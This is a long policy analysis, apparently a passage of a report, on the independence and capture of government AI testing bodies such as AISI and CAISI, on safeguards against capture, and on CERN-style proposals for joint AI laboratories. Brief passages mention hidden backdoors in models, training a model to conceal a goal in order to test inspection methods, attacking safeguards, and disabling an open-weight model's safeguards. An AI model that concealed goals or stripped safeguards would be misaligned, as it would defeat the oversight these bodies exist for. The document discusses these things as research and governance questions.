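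The Clinch River project had powerful supporters. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center writes that the Atomic Energy Commission had a large budget and was running out of work to justify it, and that President Nixon saw government-funded jobs as a way to win votes. Managers placed subcontracts all over the country. Cohen also noticed that scientists had learned to prefer big projects because small ones were easier to cut. In the bandit model, belief in Clinch River had fallen below the level at which it should be stopped, but the people who could have stopped it were judging it by something other than the value of the information.

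The synthetic fuels programme was worse, since official studies had predicted a loss from the start. Cohen and Noll wrote that it had "a quality of madness to it". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes them with approval and puts the waste at $3 billion.

Six cases can't show how often public programmes go wrong, and these were large projects meant to create new industries. The solar programme also shows how hard it is to judge a line of research early. Cohen saw no big solar industry when she spoke to Michaud, but solar panels have since become one of the cheapest sources of electricity. Other public programmes have stopped promptly. RECOVERY stopped giving patients hydroxychloroquine in June 2020, less than three months after the trial began, when the results showed no benefit. The organisers of the American hormone trial decided beforehand how much extra breast cancer they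 would accept, and an independent board recommended stopping when the results exceeded that limit.

These trials had rules and outside monitors, but they were also easier to stop, because ending a drug trial didn't require closing a building site in Tennessee. *Beyond the Technology Pork Barrel* (Hart, 2018) returned to the question using the Obama administration's energy demonstration projects. One project from that period was FutureGen, an Illinois power plant designed to capture its carbon dioxide. It had to spend its $1 billion in stimulus money by September 2015, and the Energy Department ended it that February because it would miss the deadline. The deadline worked, but it would also have ended a promising project that was running late.

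### New names and new mandates

When the British government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023, it wanted the institute to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, according to eWeek. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would have a new team on criminal misuse. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

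The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports objections from researchers, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) answered some of their concerns in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee. He wrote that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, and that AISI should still consider whether models could become dangerous without anyone misusing them. He had also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed, which gives some protection against a tester that favours models from its own country.

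The press release that renamed the institute also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. Under the agreement, another government unit would work with the company on using AI in public services. The government therefore hoped for growth and better services from a firm that its institute might have to criticise. Nothing in the announcement shows that AISI went easier on Anthropic as a result.

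The American change went further. In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. It asked CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to act as industry's main contact in the government, and to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. It also asked CAISI to represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure American dominance of international standards. CAISI later renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new instructions, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

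CAISI now has to promote the firms that it tests. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress broke it up in 1974 largely for that reason. The statement of CAISI's role tells it to look for vulnerabilities in both American and foreign systems, but mentions backdoors, or hidden ways into a system, only in connection with adversaries. If CAISI looks for backdoors only in Chinese models, it will miss any in American ones.

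NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that CAISI has published assessments of several Chinese models but has revealed little about its methods. Some of this focus on Chinese models has an innocent explanation. Their developers have published the weights, so CAISI can test them without a confidential agreement.

The government's influence became more visible in 2026. In April, Commerce chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, then replaced him within days. A Commerce official told The Daily Signal only that the department had decided to move in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). NDTV cites reports that officials forced him out over his time at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the administration gave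 no reason. That month the White House also launched a programme to coordinate reports of security flaws and did not list CAISI as a participant.

Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that by November CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the agency more attention and money. Both could happen. The halt to publication is stronger evidence of political influence than the new reporting line, because the administration reportedly ordered it and it has already limited what the public can learn. It is not known whether anyone has changed a finding.

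### What developers have to offer

The first AI safety institutes had no regulatory powers. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes their relationship with industry as close and productive, and reports concerns that it could affect the institutes' impartiality. These concerns arise mostly because testers depend on access that companies grant voluntarily, which AISI reportedly lost for a time in September 2026.

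People also move between testers and developers. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. The US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic after leaving the government. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In October 2025 Rishi Sunak, who had set up AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic.

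None of these job moves shows that a tester favoured anyone. A body that refused to hire from developers would have trouble finding people who understand the newest models. Evidence from other agencies is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases than their colleagues, perhaps to show off their skill. An AI tester is in some ways closer to the patent examiner, because both may later work for a firm whose submissions they assessed. Nobody has done a similar study of AI evaluations, and it would be difficult with so few testers and published results.

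Research on capture in AI policy has mostly collected expert opinion. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 specialists in American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 the capture of academics and 9 the management of information. The interviews show what these specialists worry about, but they don't measure how often companies succeed in influencing policy. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use safety practices, including evaluations, to steer lawmakers towards voluntary standards that the companies control. If they are right, a public tester could help developers avoid regulation even when all its results are honest, because its existence would suggest that somebody was already dealing with the danger.

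OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. A company might do this because it wants a friendly tester instead of a strict regulator, or because it wants a competent tester. One piece of evidence against capture is that AISI published unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks within weeks of the model's launch, even though it depends on OpenAI for access to the next model.

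AI testing bodies are too new to have become like the Clinch River reactor project. They are small, and most of their staff could easily find other work, but this could change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build up Britain's AI assurance industry, which tests and checks AI systems for customers and already accounts for 12,500 jobs. These firms would gain from rules that required more testing, even if the tests were useless, and AISI might find it hard to tell them that a popular test was worthless. A testing body also tends to get more money when people are alarmed. In October 2026, the Treasury promised AISI more money after a summer of incidents with AI agents. There is no evidence that AISI has exaggerated a danger, and one of the incidents was its own, but an observer who watches only for leniency towards developers would miss these pressures.

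### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | Whose influence it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for a fixed term | The government's during the term, and the staff's at its end | Staff leave as the end approaches |
| A levy on all developers | That of any firm that could stop paying | Developers expect a say in how the body works |
| A right to publish | Firms' and the government's | Developers may share less |
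| A cooling-off period before staff join a developer | Future employers' | Fewer good applicants, or the price of paid leave |
| Outside review | Everybody's, if the reviewers are independent | Delay, and the time of scarce experts |
| A second tester | Everybody's, if it has separate sponsors | Repeated work and another body that needs access |
| A stopping rule set in advance | Staff's and contractors' | It may end a trial that has become worthwhile |

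Five-year funding protects a tester best if it runs past the next election, as HEI's grant does. A levy makes payment compulsory, so no single firm can threaten to withdraw, but the industry as a whole may still have influence. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, and officials negotiate the targets for those reviews with the industry every five years. It would be safer for a legislature to set the levy and have it paid into a general fund. The tester would then have to win its budget from the government like any other agency, so it would face pressure from the government instead of the industry.

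A right to publish costs little money. The testing body could allow the usual delay for repairs before publishing, but the developer would have no veto. The government would need an exception for dangerous details, and someone outside the testing body should have to approve each use of it, because an exception meant for weapons could otherwise soon be used to withhold embarrassing results.

A ban on staff joining a developer straight after they leave is harder on a tester that already pays less than its rivals. Paying departing specialists during a six-month wait would cost the government about $78,000 each, at the average of NIST's two specialist salaries. If one in five of the 34 planned recruits left each year, the total would be roughly $550,000, or 2% of CAISI's proposed budget. A cheaper rule would bar staff from testing a developer's models if they are negotiating with that developer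 or have recently left it, but in a small team this might exclude the only person able to run the tests.

A second body could repeat a sample of evaluations. Four repeats a year would cost about $560,000, at the $140,000 per evaluation estimated earlier. The repeats would be most valuable if the second body answered to a different government, though both bodies would still be exposed to capture if they relied on the same developers. A cheaper safeguard is to separate reviewers from the people who choose the studies, as HEI does. An AI institute could do the same without new legislation.

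Stopping rules are easy to write but only useful if staff can't quietly change them. An AI tester could decide in advance to retire a test once most leading models pass it 90% of the time, or to halt a dangerous series of tests if an agent acts against an outsider. After its July incident, AISI decided for itself when to resume work. An outside panel with less at stake could have made that decision. The rule could allow extensions if someone who doesn't work in the programme had to approve each one and publish the reason. A body that maintains a large site would also need money to help staff and the surrounding town adjust. Otherwise, everyone who depends on the site would have a reason to fight the rule when it applies.

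### How an outsider could detect capture

The most direct check for capture is to compare what a tester finds with what it publishes. A regular count of completed evaluations and published results, broken down by developer and country, would show whether the tester had stopped publishing results about particular firms. Delays are also informative, especially if unfavourable results take months longer to publish than favourable ones. When staff leave for a developer, an observer would want to know whether they had worked on its models, and how severe their findings were compared with those of colleagues who stayed. Signs that a programme has lost its purpose include missed stopping dates, goals that change after each failure, and a growing share of the budget spent on buildings and contractors.

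Capture is slow to detect from test scores alone. Suppose two testers each independently find a serious fault with probability 0.6. If both are honest, the first will miss 40% of the faults that the second finds. If the first hides a third of what it finds, it will appear to miss 60%. It takes about 40 faults to tell these two rates apart with reasonable confidence, and by then the models would be long out of date. An auditor with access to the first tester's internal records could discover the concealment from a single suppressed report.

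Britain and the United States both have public auditors who could do this with the right security clearances. Outsiders without clearance have to rely on disclosure, which has become harder to obtain in the United States. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the administration's voluntary AI testing scheme and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, later declined to hand over key documents. There may be good security reasons for keeping some of them secret, but an auditor could confirm that without publishing the documents.

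## CERN and the proposals for a CERN for AI

Most of the AI testers described so far each belong to a single government, which can rename them, cut their budgets or stop them from publishing. A laboratory owned jointly by many governments would be harder for any one of them to control. People who want such a laboratory for AI usually cite CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a model, but they disagree about what the AI laboratory would do. Some want it to build frontier models, while others want it to study safety, test companies' models or supply computing power. On 2 December 2026, seven European countries launched a joint AI laboratory with more than €1 billion in announced resources. Its founders want it to do research and help start new companies.

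### How CERN works

By the end of the Second World War, many of Europe's physicists had left for the United States, and no European country could pay alone for accelerators like the ones American laboratories were building. Twelve countries signed a convention to build them together, and CERN was established when the convention took effect on 29 September 1954. By 2025 it had 25 member states. The convention limits CERN to pure research, rules out work for military purposes, and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them available.

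Each member pays in proportion to its national income, averaged over several years, up to a maximum share. Contributions have recently totalled about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, so a country with 5% of the members' combined income pays about 60 million. The Council decides the programme and the budget, and each member has one vote, whatever it pays. Most decisions need only a simple majority, though the Council tries to get close to unanimity. Members have also been able to stay out of a programme. Britain declined to join a large accelerator project that CERN planned in the late 1960s, and joined only after a redesign made it cheaper.

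This arrangement has given CERN a steadier income than a single government might have provided. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have been more powerful than anything at CERN, after spending about $2 billion on it. CERN's Council approved the Large Hadron Collider the following year. Members kept paying for the 15 years the collider took to produce its first collisions, including more than a year lost to an electrical fault.

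The treaty may not be the only explanation, since the estimated cost of the American machine had more than doubled. Joint ownership also doesn't guarantee success. ITER, a fusion reactor that seven partners are building in France, is also based on a treaty. The partners originally expected to switch it on around 2016, but in 2024 its managers scheduled research to start in 2034.

### What a tester could copy

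A country that left CERN could still read its papers, so governments could free-ride on it as firms do on one another's trials. But the country would lose its vote, its companies would have less chance of winning CERN's contracts, and its scientists might lose their place in the teams that see the data first. The United States, which is not a member, put $531 million into the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors, and its physicists work on the experiments. An AI testing body could likewise publish its results for everyone and give members extra benefits, such as early warnings, training for their own testers and copies of its tests.

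CERN also has a good check on its results, because two teams collect data separately. The teams, of about 3,000 scientists each, built the collider's main detectors, ATLAS and CMS, to different designs. When they announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012, each had found it in its own data. This is an expensive form of the second tester discussed in the previous section, but the teams share the collider, which is the most expensive part. Two teams of AI testers could share a simulated network and a secure building in the same way, while writing their own tasks and judging the results separately.

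Other features of CERN are less useful to an AI tester, because CERN studies particles, which nobody owns, while an AI tester studies commercial products. The company that owns an AI system can refuse to provide it for testing, demand secrecy or hire away the tester's staff.

CERN also studies particles that don't change, so physicists could wait 15 years for a collider. An AI developer may replace a model before a tester has written its report. CERN can publish nearly everything because findings such as the mass of the Higgs boson can't be used to do much harm, but an AI tester that did the same would sometimes publish instructions for an attack.

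CERN is therefore a better guide to how governments can share the cost and control of a laboratory than to how the laboratory could test a company's product. Public crash testing and the reference laboratories are closer models for the testing.

### Different jobs under the same name

*Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here's How to Move It Forward* (2017), a New York Times essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, was an early proposal for an international AI project like CERN. The project would teach machines to read, and the result would be a public good. Marcus thought that university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems, and that companies such as Google and Facebook had the money but preferred narrow problems with a quick return. Part of this diagnosis is out of date, because companies have since spent enormous sums on general-purpose models that read well. His point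 about incentives has held up better, and it now applies to safety trials, whose benefits a company can't keep to itself.

Later authors used the comparison for different kinds of institution. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, published an essay in 2024 on what an international AI research organisation might address. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) discusses a joint "megaproject" as one way for governments to direct the supply of computing power, along with steering it towards beneficial uses and spreading it more evenly between countries. For a designated experimenter, it is more useful to sort the proposals by the body's task, because the task determines what the body needs from companies.

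**Building frontier models.** The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wants Europe to have a laboratory that develops advanced AI alongside the companies. In a December 2024 blog post, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, went further and proposed pooling the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, so that developers would no longer have to cut corners to beat one another.

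Some proposals would also ban everyone else from building such systems. In the Financial Times in 2023, Ian Hogarth, who later chaired AISI, described an "island", a sealed, highly secure facility where researchers would work on the most powerful AI. Companies could sell the results only after they had been proved safe. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made a similar proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, with a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI development outside the consortium.

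The laboratory would research safety by borrowing companies' models and looking for ways to make them more reliable and harder to misuse. It might train its own models for experiments, but it would not try to compete with the best commercial ones.

An international body would test AI models, as AISI and CAISI do for their own governments. The leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI asked UN members to explore something similar.

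A CERN for AI could supply computing power to scientists and companies, who would bring their own projects to a public machine as physicists bring experiments to CERN. In February 2025, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" and called the scheme "akin to a CERN for AI", according to Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development*. The Commission first planned four gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. By July 2026 it was offering €10 billion for seven and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to WPXI's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*.

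### The Safety Project and the Collaborative

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares four possible institutions. A panel of experts would try to reach a scientific consensus on AI's risks and opportunities, and a second organisation would set safety standards and might check whether countries follow them. Neither would run a laboratory. The other two are an AI Safety Project and a Frontier AI Collaborative, and many people would call either one a CERN for AI.

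Ho and colleagues model only the Safety Project on CERN and ITER. It would have a lot of computing power, its own engineers, and access to leading models through agreements with their developers. Leading researchers would study how to build and deploy advanced AI so that it is reliable and harder to misuse. They would also evaluate dangerous abilities and develop methods for monitoring models in use. The argument for funding it jointly is the same as for any designated experimenter.

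The Frontier AI Collaborative would obtain or develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries that the market serves badly. For example, a company may have little reason to support a language whose speakers have little money, or may charge more than a poor country's hospitals can pay. The Collaborative is modelled on Gavi, which helps poor countries buy vaccines, and on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank. It could also offer its technology as a reward to countries that agree to regulate AI strictly, and use the technology to fix security flaws in critical infrastructure.

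The Collaborative has to spread a technology that people can use for harm as well as good, so the more it succeeds, the greater the danger. It might have to exclude governments likely to misuse the technology, or require them to accept common rules first. Ho and colleagues also doubt that access alone would help poor countries much if they lack the schools, data centres and local companies to use the technology. The money for the Collaborative might do more good in an ordinary aid programme.

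The main obstacle to the Safety Project is that developers may not lend it their models, because its researchers could copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or learn enough about its design to build a similar one. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting membership, dividing up information inside the Project, and reviewing research before publication. They add that researchers who need the weights to study what happens inside a model may be able to use an older, less sensitive one.

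This last suggestion is practical and easier to follow now than it was in 2023. Open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones at hacking, so a joint laboratory could begin work without anyone's permission. It might train a model to conceal a goal, for example, and test whether inspection methods can find it. But an experiment on an old model can't show whether a new closed model has a dangerous fault. To find that out, the Project, like AISI, would need a company to lend it the new model or a law requiring access.

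Ho and colleagues don't reach a firm conclusion on whether the Safety Project would be the best way to do safety research. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they knew firsthand why a company might refuse access.

### What it would cost to build at the frontier

CFG's *Building CERN for AI* estimates that the most expensive version would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. Most of the money would come from the EU, member countries and private partners. The laboratory could raise more by licensing its technology, renting out computing power and accepting industry money for particular programmes.

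At €10–12 billion a year, the proposed laboratory would cost eight or nine times what CERN's members contribute and more than 100 times AISI's budget. This is still a small fraction of what the largest American technology companies are investing. The laboratory would need to spend more in later years if the cost of training a leading model kept rising. AI chips also become outdated within a few years, whereas CERN can use a collider for decades.

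CFG commissioned a legal analysis that recommends a Joint Undertaking, a type of partnership that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The EU already uses this form for EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers. Europe would not have to negotiate and ratify a new treaty, and CFG argues that the form would combine accountability with some of the flexibility of a start-up. But the laboratory, unlike CERN, would be part of the EU's legal system. A country outside the EU would probably have to join on terms that the EU had largely settled.

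The planned sources of income would also give the laboratory conflicting incentives. A body that earns money from licences has a reason to withhold some results from firms that haven't paid. This may be acceptable for a new product, but a warning about a dangerous fault is most useful when every firm can get it free. Ho and colleagues make this distinction in their proposed Safety Project, which would publish safety findings and could license other inventions to member states.

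### What Europe has set up

Von der Leyen promised in 2024 to create a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. The result was RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), which the Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025. It supports AI research and the use of AI in other sciences, but has no single laboratory like CERN's.

In October 2026 the Commission invited companies and foundations to contribute to RAISE in kind. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), Google DeepMind, Mistral and Nvidia were among the first to commit, and contributions can be access to advanced models, computing power, data or training. A company that gives scientists access to a model to study proteins, for example, hasn't agreed to let anyone test the model with its safeguards off.

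The newest project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched in Paris with the European Commission. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes it as a non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for private investors and needs more computing power and engineering than universities have. The founders hope it will keep talented researchers in Europe, follow open-science principles and lead to new companies.

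Most of the announced funding is private. The founding partners, which include the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group, have committed €800 million over five years. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that this includes money, computing time and engineering help, and that the founders have not said how much will be cash or what each company will give. The total of more than €1 billion therefore includes the value of computing time and engineering help, which the laboratory can't spend on salaries.

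Governments may add 100 million hours of computing time a year for five years. The Élysée's release says they are "planning" this, but Libnanews and Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* report that they are still studying it. The countries have not announced which machines they would use or how they would divide the hours. An hour means one graphics processor running for one hour, so each year's allowance would keep about 11,400 processors running continuously, about a ninth as many as one planned gigafactory would have. A training run that used 100,000 processors for 90 days would need 216 million hours, or more than two years' allowance.

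EFAI will consist of a public consortium of the participating countries and a laboratory, which will be a non-profit European company. The consortium will hold the computing time and own shares in the laboratory. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time between them. A committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help choose its leaders, its first lines of research and the rules for using public resources. Work should begin in the second quarter of 2027, and other countries can join.

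The planned research covers models of the physical world, new ways for machines to learn, simulation and tools for scientific discovery. Libnanews and Super Express don't mention safety testing in their accounts of the plans. According to the Élysée's release, the purpose is to achieve breakthroughs and create start-ups, which is a different job from testing other companies' models. The laboratory's future leaders will set the first programmes, so they could still add safety research, but the founders have not announced any arrangement to borrow models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

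EFAI resembles an earlier plan with nearly the same name. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* describes a European Frontier AI Initiative that France, Germany and the Commission meant to launch in the first quarter of 2026. In February 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reported that its funding, location and leadership were undecided (Bertuzzi, 2026). If EFAI grew out of this plan, it launched about nine months late, and its founders still have to appoint a director. Such a delay matters little for ten-year research, but a testing body would have missed several generations of models.

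The EU is also supporting EUROPA, a project to build an openly available frontier model that works in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. EUROPA's task is closer to the Frontier AI Collaborative's than to a testing body's.

Announced sums don't reliably show how much new work these projects will pay for. Warso (2026), in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, shows that the Commission often combines previously committed funds under a new headline. In April 2026 it celebrated €1 billion in funding calls for the use of AI, although in 2018 it had aimed to invest at least that much in AI every year. The €200 billion that von der Leyen announced in February 2025 included €150 billion from private investors, who attached conditions about European policy. If a testing body depended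 on such investors, they could press for looser rules as well as lenient tests.

### The case against a joint laboratory

Critics of the plans to build models often argue that a public laboratory with a fraction of the leading companies' resources would produce models that trail theirs and that few people would use. EFAI's founders can reply that they want to explore other kinds of AI, where a small group might still make a discovery. This is reasonable as long as nobody also expects EFAI to match the best commercial models. A safety laboratory needs access to leading models but doesn't have to build them.

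A joint laboratory meant to calm the race could also speed it up. If it publishes its methods, companies will use them, and if its models are good, companies will hurry to stay ahead. Brundage's proposal is meant to avoid this by bringing competitors into the same project, so its success depends on how many of them join.

Suppose each of five developers has a 3% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and a careful joint laboratory would have a 1% chance. The five developers alone have about a 14% chance of at least one accident. If the laboratory joins them as a sixth developer, this rises to 15%. If it replaces three of them, the chance falls to about 7%, and if it replaces all five, to 1%. These figures don't account for changes in how the remaining companies behave or for how bad each accident would be. A laboratory that had absorbed every competitor would probably have a more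 powerful system than any of them had before.

The companies have little reason to merge their most valuable work into a public project unless governments force them to or pay them a great deal. The United States and China would also have to trust each other with the results. CERN's members never asked their companies to give up anything comparable. Governments can easily set up a project that only adds another laboratory. One that replaces the companies' own work might reduce the danger most, but it is by far the hardest to set up.

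CERN's duty to publish helped reassure governments that it was not a weapons laboratory, but an AI laboratory with the same duty would give everyone access to dangerous methods. Even an AI laboratory that kept secrets would have to share them among staff from many countries. EFAI has promised open science but, as Libnanews notes, has not yet decided on the licences for its results and models. It could publish most of its simulation research with little risk. It would need stricter rules if one of its models proved good at hacking, and it would be better to write them before anyone had a result to protect.

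Ho and colleagues worry that a joint safety laboratory would hire people away from the companies' own safety teams. Researchers who work next to the developers understand the newest models better and can stop a bad decision before the company acts on it. Suppose a researcher is only a third as productive at the joint laboratory because she sees less of the newest models. If five companies use her findings, her work is worth 5/3 as much as when it served one company. If only one uses them, it is worth a third as much. The move therefore does harm unless the laboratory's results reach the whole industry. Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers could hold posts at both the laboratory and a company, which would keep them close to the models but give them an employer whose products they might have to criticise.

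The plans for a single project raise the question of who would control it. CERN's rule of one vote per country works partly because no member could use the Council to gain power over the others. If a council controlled the world's most capable AI, a majority of its members could use it against the minority, and the country hosting the machines could seize them. Supporters reply that a few company executives already make decisions of this kind, and that governments at least answer to voters, but this is true of only some governments. A single project would also remove the rivals who now expose one another's mistakes, and Arrow's argument for starting several lines of research applies fully to it.

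A laboratory also appeals to politicians more than an inspectorate does, and may draw their attention away from it. The EU AI Office wanted 38 more staff in 2026 to enforce existing rules. At an assumed €150,000 each, they would cost €5.7 million a year, less than 4% of the average annual commitment from EFAI's private partners. Cancelling EFAI would not have given the AI Office any of this support, because AMD's computing time can't pay for inspectors. But ministers and officials have limited time, and announcing a laboratory lets them show they are acting on AI without confronting a developer.

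The history of nuclear research suggests that governments can support both open research and inspection if they keep the two apart. CERN was founded in 1954 to do open research. In 1957, governments founded a separate body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and analyses the samples in its own laboratories. An international AI tester would have more in common with the Agency than with CERN, and it would face the Agency's problems too. Ho and colleagues note that the more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is for countries to agree on it.

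### Which versions would be designated experimenters

| Version | Main task | Access to companies' models | Cost | Where the danger is | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder alongside companies | Develop advanced AI | Not needed | €30–35 billion over three years in CFG's plan; over €1 billion announced for EFAI | At the laboratory and at every company | Member states and funders |
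| Single world project | Replace competing developers | Companies hand over their work | More than a builder that only competes | Mostly at one project | The participating governments, if they can agree |
| AI Safety Project | Make AI safer | Agreements with developers | No estimate from Ho and colleagues | At the laboratory, and in any borrowed weights | Its founders, with developers able to withhold models |
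| Joint tester | Find dangerous abilities and faults | Agreements or law | AISI, a national tester, has about £66 million a year | In the tests | Member states |
| Public computing | Run other people's projects | Not needed | €10 billion in EU money for seven gigafactories | With the users | The EU and the operators |

The joint tester is a designated experimenter, since it would run trials for every developer and government. The Safety Project would be one only when it runs trials, such as attacking several companies' safeguards with the same method. Some of its other work would be ordinary research that puts nobody at risk and that universities could do as well.

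A builder becomes a designated experimenter only if it runs trials for others and shares what it learns. In the bandit example from the second section, a firm that counts only its own gains gives up much sooner than a body that counts the gains of ten firms. A public laboratory that keeps its findings to build a successful model of its own will behave like the single firm, even though taxpayers fund it. CFG's laboratory could behave like either the firm or the body, depending on how much of its income had to come from licences.

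Users of public computing centres decide which trials to run, so the centres are not designated experimenters. The centres could make trials cheaper by reserving time for safety work, but someone else would still have to design the experiments and obtain the models.

Building models also conflicts with testing them. A company that might lend its model to a neutral tester would hesitate to show the weights to a laboratory developing a rival, and customers would have reason to doubt that laboratory's findings about the company's product. A joint laboratory that did both would need a separate director, staff and computers for testing, and even then some companies would refuse to share their weights.

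EFAI could run some useful trials without this conflict. One per cent of its planned computing time would run about 114 processors all year, enough for several copies of a large open-weight model. Its researchers could disable the model's safeguards, train it further and publish what they learned about its weaknesses, without asking the developer.
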